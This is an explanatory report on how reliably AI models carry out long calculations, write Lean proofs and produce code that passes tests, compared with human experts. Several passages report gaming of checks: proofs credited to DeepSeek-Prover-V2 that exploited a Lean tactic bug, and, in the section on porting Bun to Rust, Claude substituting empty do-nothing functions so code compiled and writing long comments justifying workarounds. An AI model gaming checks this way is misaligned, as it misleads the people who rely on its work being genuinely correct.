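A long calculation requires a very low error rate at each step, because a single error usually spoils the result. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n flawless steps is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps is flawless only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error, the error rate per step has to be about one in ten million.

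Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of 1,000 flawless steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 90% |

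Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 99.99% lets it manage tasks ten times as long, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of short questions.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. If the model does correct itself, the formula can greatly underestimate its accuracy. For example, if a model slips on 0.1% of steps but repairs nine slips out of ten, only 0.01% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. The formula overestimates accuracy if one slip leads to others.

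### Carrying out a known procedure

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can follow a simple procedure. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even a wrong one, so carried-over errors don't explain the decline.

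To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made a new one at turn 100, so their errors were not independent. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but they too got worse after a faulty one.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may push a model toward the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the text. But the history also left out the models' earlier reasoning, so they may have started afresh each turn. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning training, so it is unclear how much the training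 contributed.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few without written reasoning, but R1, trained from the same base model, could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

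### Voting at every step

Another way to reduce errors is to attempt each step several times and take a vote. If three attempts each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. Over a million steps, that would still allow about 300 errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses a stricter vote. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

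MAKER made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it gains a lead of k votes first with probability

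p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model's error rate on short responses was roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a billion steps, so the model solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would solve the puzzle only 35% of the time. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

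MAKER made every move correctly, although the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the number of these double errors by discarding responses that were badly formatted or over 750 tokens, because such responses often came from confused reasoning. Voting cannot correct a step on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

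Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the length of task a model could complete. MAKER probably did better because it removed errors before they could affect later steps, while Sinha and colleagues voted on finished answers, when most attempts at a long task already contain an error. MAKER could catch errors early because its researchers had already divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy. A short program also solves the puzzle exactly, so the experiment is evidence about how reliably models carry out a known method, not about whether they can find one.

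### Arithmetic without a calculator

Small models do badly at multiplication when they have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 problems without letting them write out any working. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Qwen3.5-2B correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 26.5% of the time. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so a rough estimate would rarely expose them.

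Written reasoning helps most with long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested larger models on 44 kinds of basic number task, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. On the longer inputs, GPT-5.4 scored 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0%. Gemini 3 improved from 63.4% to 85.0% when Ni raised its reasoning setting from minimal to high, but it used 21 times as many tokens. On the shorter inputs, the same change lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra reasoning can also introduce errors.

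Newer models are much more accurate at plain sums and products. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens.

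GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones. The 40 longest sums contain 26,000 columns of digits, so if each wrong answer came from a single mistake, the model made a mistake in about one column in 8,700.

Even a perfect score on 220 problems is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.4%, so a sample of this size cannot establish a very low error rate. Mohsenvand therefore built a system, also called Sketchpad, whose accuracy does not have to be estimated from a sample. A program lays out the calculation as a person would on paper and shows a model with 0.8 billion parameters three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, any carry and the next operation. In addition, each column has two cells that each hold a digit or a blank, plus a possible carry, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. All the operations together have 2,446 cases.

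Mohsenvand trained the model directly on a finite set of cases and checked every one. A Lean proof shows that a model that is right on all of them is right on calculations of any length, provided the surrounding program works correctly. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems. The guarantee depends on hiding earlier steps from the model. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests is enough if each step can depend on the steps before it, as in ordinary written reasoning.

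### Training on arithmetic puzzles

RLVR has produced large gains on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) trained a small model on Countdown with RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. On 1,024 new problems, accuracy rose from 26.4% after fine-tuning to 50.6% after reinforcement learning.

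With a calculator, the same amount of training raised accuracy from 35.8% to 56.6%. A different algorithm, which skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, reached 66.0%. The remaining 34% error rate shows the limits of a calculator on this task, since it can confirm that an expression misses the target but can't find a better one. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%, so training mostly taught the model to find on its first attempt answers it could already find in several.

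In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a student project at Stanford, Gupta trained a model with half a billion parameters, raising its accuracy from 28.1% to 56.3%. Nothing else Gupta tried raised it further, including starting with easier problems, sampling more varied answers and fine-tuning the model on its own successes. By the end of training, 26% of the model's responses contained no answer, almost always because they reached the length limit while the model was still searching. Penalising these responses made them rarer, but the model gave more wrong answers instead. Doubling the length limit lowered accuracy to 47.7%.

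Eleven of the 50 test problems remained unsolved after 64 attempts in each of five versions of the experiment. All eleven required multiplication or division. The model could calculate that 78/39 = 2, but it did not combine such steps into a full solution, so it received no reward on these problems. The test was small and involved a single model, so the exact boundary between solved and unsolved problems may not hold for other problems or models.

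### Calculators and code

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that a calculator removes nearly all arithmetic errors from pure multiplication if the model uses it properly. Word problems with large numbers were harder, because the model also had to work out what to calculate. GPT-OSS-120B got 65% of these right when it could choose whether to use the calculator. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, did worse the more it used the calculator. It scored 14% when it could use the calculator on at most a fifth of the problems, but 2% when it used the calculator on nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that benefit from longer reasoning.

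Writing a program has a similar effect to using a calculator. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy falls more slowly as the number of operations grows when a model writes code than when it reasons in prose, although on some other test sets the advantage shrank or reversed. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that code improved accuracy only modestly, mainly by preventing slips such as lost minus signs. Running code makes the calculation exact, but the model can still choose the wrong formula.

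### Comparison with people

People mistype about one spreadsheet cell in a hundred, according to research by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, reported in The Independent. At that rate, a sheet of 100 independent entries has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Even in a greatly simplified task, the error rate was 2% of cells, and novices and experts had similar rates, according to a Society of Actuaries article (2008).

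Panko found errors in 30% of the spreadsheets he examined. If each cell independently had a 1% chance of containing an error, spreadsheets of only about 35 cells would reach that rate. Many real spreadsheets are much larger, so people probably correct many of their errors, or the inspections missed some.

These studies did not use the problems that Mohsenvand gave to models, so any comparison is indirect. But multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. Someone who got one in 1,000 of them wrong, a tenth of the rate for mistyped cells, would get all 400 right only 67% of the time, and could still make mistakes adding them up. The three leading models made no errors when multiplying numbers of this size or on sums shorter than 300 digits, so they almost certainly make fewer errors on these tasks than people working by hand.

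Accountants and clerks, however, rarely calculate by hand. A spreadsheet does their arithmetic exactly, just as code does for a model, and the remaining errors come from entering the wrong number or choosing the wrong formula. Neither the spreadsheet studies nor the tests of models with tools show whether people or models make fewer of these errors. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same documents and software and count the wrong cells.

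## Has checked training taken models past expert mathematicians?

In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded only the final answer. A program can grade an AIME answer without looking at the reasoning, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But mathematicians mostly produce proofs, and a faulty argument can lead to the right number. For a proof, an expert reader or a proof assistant such as Lean has to check the argument itself.

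### From olympiad problems to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students, sets six problems that require full proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning with Lean as its proof checker, so its reward depended on the whole proof. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

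At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose and within the contest's time limit. Both scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A few students did better than the models, with full marks.

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialists. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In May, another internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that grid-like arrangements were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family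 of better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

### Error rates in the October 2026 release

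On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and a fix to an outdated citation.

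The error rate is at least 0.4% (three in 722). That figure counts only the errors that someone found within a day and that OpenAI could not repair. If experts had properly checked only 72 of the manuscripts by then (an invented number), including all three faulty ones, the error rate among the checked manuscripts would be about 4%. Careful readers can also miss a flaw for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the gap in it 11 years later.

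According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It got results on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. This figure doesn't give the error rate, because the model was very reliable if it admitted failure on the other 3,600 or so, but very unreliable if it wrote false proofs for them that OpenAI discarded.

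About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because a single mistake placed at random would fall in a manuscript without Lean code more than half the time.

### How Lean checks a proof

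In Lean, a theorem is a formal statement, and its proof is a chain of steps leading to exactly that statement. Take the theorem that the square of an even number is even, where "n is even" means that n = 2k for some whole number k. The proof takes the k that belongs to n and offers 2k² as the matching number for n². It then has to establish that

(2k)² = 2 × (2k²)

by citing laws of multiplication that Lean has already accepted. A small program called the kernel confirms that 2k² is a whole number, that each cited law exists and applies to these expressions, and that the steps together give the required equation. If the proof offered 2k instead of 2k², the equation would not follow and the kernel would reject the whole proof.

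People and models rarely write out every step of a proof. They use commands called tactics, which search for steps automatically, and the kernel checks the resulting steps however the tactic found them. Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says this library is the main reason to choose Lean, and describes how AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers with Lean.

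The kernel is software and can have bugs. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. A compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, so Breitner also produced a version in a different programming language.

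Models have already benefited from a fault in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, one tactic could report success without giving the kernel a complete proof to check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but a model trained by reinforcement learning could learn such a shortcut because it earns a reward.

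### Two theorems that no expert had proved

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was over 250,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

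The proof was too long to referee in the usual way, but volunteers checked it by computer within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves matches Mathlib's statement word for word. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof.

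Alpöge guided Claude's work on this proof over several months, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The result therefore shows what a specialist and a model can do together.

The models contributed more to the other theorem, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that differ only in their plus and minus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant is quick to compute, but the work required by the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could avoid such rapid growth.

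Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture less than four hours apart on the same day in November 2026. Anthropic's has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). In over forty years, nobody had proved a lower limit on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of a matrix with m rows that grew faster than m² log m. The new proofs show that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of m. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

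According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, while researchers helped with the presentation. Experts had not found such a proof in 47 years, so the models went further than experts had on this problem.

It is less clear how much of this success came from training on checked answers. OpenAI attributed its 2025 olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computation while answering, and Google DeepMind mentioned reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data. OpenAI described the model behind the unit-distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Anthropic described its model as "an internal research model" without saying how it was trained. Reinforcement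 learning with verifiable rewards probably contributed to all of these results, but none of the descriptions separates its effect from the effects of larger models or longer reasoning.

Lean also makes published proofs more reliable without any training. If only 1% of a model's proofs were correct, 300 independent attempts would include at least one correct proof 95% of the time, and Lean could pick it out. A model can therefore have a high error rate even if all its published Lean proofs are correct.

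### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement says what its author meant. Buzzard's post for Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, so people would discover the mistake when every attempt failed.

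A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of one of Erdős's problems that was easier than the problem he had intended. Contradictory conditions are worse still, since any conclusion follows from them. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without warning. For example, division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers.

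For the Riemann hypothesis, people could rely on a statement that experts had vetted long before the proof appeared. Other theorems need much longer definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is more than ten thousand pages long. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no mistake in the definitions made the statement false, but a mistake could still have made it weaker than the intended theorem.

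Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. In his post, Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among 290 of OpenAI's October theorems, or 13%. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that Lean code existed could easily assume it covered the main theorem.

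*ProofVMM* (2026) describes a similar case in which an AI agent's work contained 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, none of which helped prove the target. The agent spent several turns on lemmas about a product of 1152² input vectors before it opened a project file showing that 1152 counted something else.

A theorem can also be correct when its written proof is faulty. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written proof. In such a case, Lean's check supports the theorem but not the written proof.

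### How common are misstated theorems?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test models, along with later versions of those collections. Their programs searched for warning signs such as division by a quantity that might be zero. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong.

These figures do not give an error rate. Many of the audit's findings were false alarms, and it counted some faults several times because it covered 13 overlapping versions, seven of them descended from one collection. Half of the 398 proven faults came from a single collection, ProverBench, where 199 statements were written as axioms, so a model could "prove" them by citing them. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5% if each affected a different problem.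 This is also a minimum, since a program cannot tell whether a plausible statement matches the original question.

Faulty statements can make a model's score too low or too high. The auditors corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave them to two models that had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too easy lowered the models' scores.

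Experts also make mistakes when they formalise theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months stating the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra look for errors. The models found mistakes that the human review had missed in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). The researchers confirmed and fixed them, and nobody had found another by the time of the paper.

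### Errors in published mathematics

The same audit gives a rare measurement of errors in papers by leading mathematicians. Of the 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, 7 (14%) omitted an assumption without which the main theorem was false. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava needs n ≥ 3 because it fails for n = 2. One by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a certain set to be nonempty. Browning and colleagues list ten slips, including some that the human review had caught. Five of the ten concern such small or empty cases, and the researchers call essentially all ten trivial.

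Most of the theorems, once corrected, have turned out to be true. By October 2, 2026, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50. At most ten, or 20%, are therefore false, and the true share is probably far lower, since a missing proof may only mean that the theorem is hard to formalise. The Lean proofs may differ from the published ones, so they don't show that the published arguments are free of gaps. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean.

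The 14% for the *Annals* and the 0.4% for OpenAI's manuscripts are not comparable, because the first counts small omissions that an intensive audit found and the second counts fatal errors that readers noticed in a day. A Lean proof of a carefully vetted statement is more trustworthy than a refereed article, whoever wrote it. The 55% of OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean code would need the same audit as the *Annals* papers for a fair comparison.

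It is fairer to compare a new AI manuscript with a new human draft than with a refereed article. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo had not considered the draft ready. A single attempt at an exceptionally hard problem is also not enough to estimate an error rate for human drafts.

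## Do models that pass the tests write better code than expert programmers?

A Lean proof covers every case of a theorem. Programs rarely come with such proofs, so most reinforcement learning on code relies on tests, which cover only the inputs that someone chose.

A unit test runs code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. In training, the model's programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, and a program usually earns the reward only if it passes every test. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way on 26,000 Python problems with at least five tests each. The model's accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, rose from 25.1% to 38.2%.

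### What a passed test proves

A single failed test proves that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right. A passed test proves only that the program works on that input. Take this function, which is meant to report whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function meant to identify leap years returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by 4, and the tests cover 1996, 2000, 2019, 2023 and 2024. The function passes all five tests, but it is wrong because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. It incorrectly counts 1900 and 2100 as leap years. The test for 2000 does not catch the error, even though 2000 is divisible by 100, because 2000 is also divisible by 400.

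In any 400 consecutive years, the function is wrong about three, or 0.75%. If someone picks n test years at random, the function passes every test with probability

(1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

which is 96% for 5 tests and 5% for 400. A programmer who remembers the rule needs only one test, the year 1900, to catch the mistake. In training, this function would earn the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO would make both more probable.

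### How often tests give the wrong verdict

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years the usual measure of a model's coding ability. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that measured success (pass@k) fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. The programs had not changed, so some that passed the original tests were wrong.

Larger test sets also give wrong results. MBPP is a similar collection of beginner-level tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of programs that an extended set of MBPP tests had rejected. The original tests had accepted 15.3% of these programs, but inspection showed that only about half of the programs in that 15.3% were wrong.

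SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the existing code), which counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but would still pass. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. These figures measure how many tasks have a loophole, and a model trying to fix the bug will use one much less often. Having language models write replacement tests did not solve the problem, because 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

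Tests written by people can also reject correct programs. If a problem asks for any two numbers that add up to 10, "3 7" and "4 6" are both correct, but a test that expects "3 7" will reject "4 6". Zheng and colleagues had a language model sort 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.57% of them needed more than an exact comparison of outputs. Most of these had several valid answers, and the rest required a tolerance for rounding. Exact comparison rejected 59% of the reference solutions to these problems.

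The remedy is a "special judge", a small program that checks whether an output satisfies the problem. Zheng and colleagues had language models write the judges and tested them on 27 hard contest problems. The judges accepted at least 90% of the right submissions, but they also accepted between 11% and 16% of the wrong ones. (In training, they improved the model's results over exact comparison.)

### Programming contests

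Contest organisers put much more work into their tests, which they design to catch plausible wrong solutions and keep hidden from contestants. A contest also has people working on the same new problems under the same rules, which is rare in comparisons of models with programmers.

An AI system based on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra model outscored every contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for high-school students, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The system scored 535.4 of 600 points under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

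It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The contest version of Nemotron-3-Ultra received only additional fine-tuning. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters received both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which together raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291. A procedure that repeatedly wrote, evaluated and refined programs then added slightly more points than the training had, raising the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

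IOI contestants can try again after a failed submission, so an IOI score is closer to pass@k, with the organisers' tests as the checker, than to first-attempt accuracy. The same was true at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best university team solved 11. The system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, but it needed nine submissions for the other.

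Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, finished first and an OpenAI model second in the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, where finalists had ten hours to find the best solution they could to an optimisation problem. Solutions to such a problem are only better or worse than each other, so a checker can't simply mark one right.

The best systems now make fewer errors than the best contestants on short, fully specified problems. Most professional programming is different because the request is often vague, the program already has hundreds of thousands of lines, and other people have to read and change the new code for years.

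### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers of open-source projects are experienced programmers who decide whether to merge proposed changes, called patches. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' judgement with the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a model whose patches pass the tests 60% of the time would produce an acceptable patch only about 30% of the time.

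The patches came from agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) released between mid-2024 and mid-to-late 2025. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. The result therefore shows that test scores overstate how useful such agents are without feedback, but the agents might have met the maintainers' standard if they had been able to revise their patches.

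A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades patches by the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed "blockers", faults that would stop a merge. Some concern behaviour, such as failing a hidden test or breaking an existing feature. Others concern the size of the change or the way the code is written. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and a patch without one earns points for meeting the remaining criteria.

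Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. The agent has to write its own tests, which the grader runs on the unrepaired code. If they pass, they cannot detect the bug, and the agent fails that criterion. If a good patch would fail a hidden test only because it uses a different function name, a language model adapts the test. Another model grades readability and style, so part of the score depends on that model's judgment.

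Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, averaging 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These averages imply about 87% on the easiest 50 and about 55% on the middle 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Newer models have since replaced both, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark.

One of the tasks shows why correct behaviour may not be enough. It asked for a new function that would print all of a C++ program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user would see the right text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block the patch. A reward based only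 on the tests would have given the patch full marks, so training on that reward would not discourage this kind of code.

Such a patch is not a wrong answer, so a low FrontierCode score does not mean that the code fails. Lu and colleagues also published no expert baseline, and a skilled programmer new to the project might well break some of the maintainer's rules too. Their company, Cognition, sells coding agents, though it did not rank its own product.

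Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From August 1 to October 18, they succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Part of the difference may be that monitoring often means recognising familiar signs of trouble, while code that runs models has to be both correct and fast on particular hardware.

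In October, the agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give them, so better models may not explain the whole rise. OpenAI defined these tasks by how long a person would need, which assumes that a person could finish them, but it did not measure how often people succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" in interviews.

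### Moving Bun to another language

Models do much better when the tests are thorough and an existing program defines the right behaviour. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

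The project already had a large test suite in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. For example, they caught code that compiled without errors but freed the same memory twice.

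When the goal was only to make the code compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours. The later goal of passing the whole test suite was much harder to meet with empty functions. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

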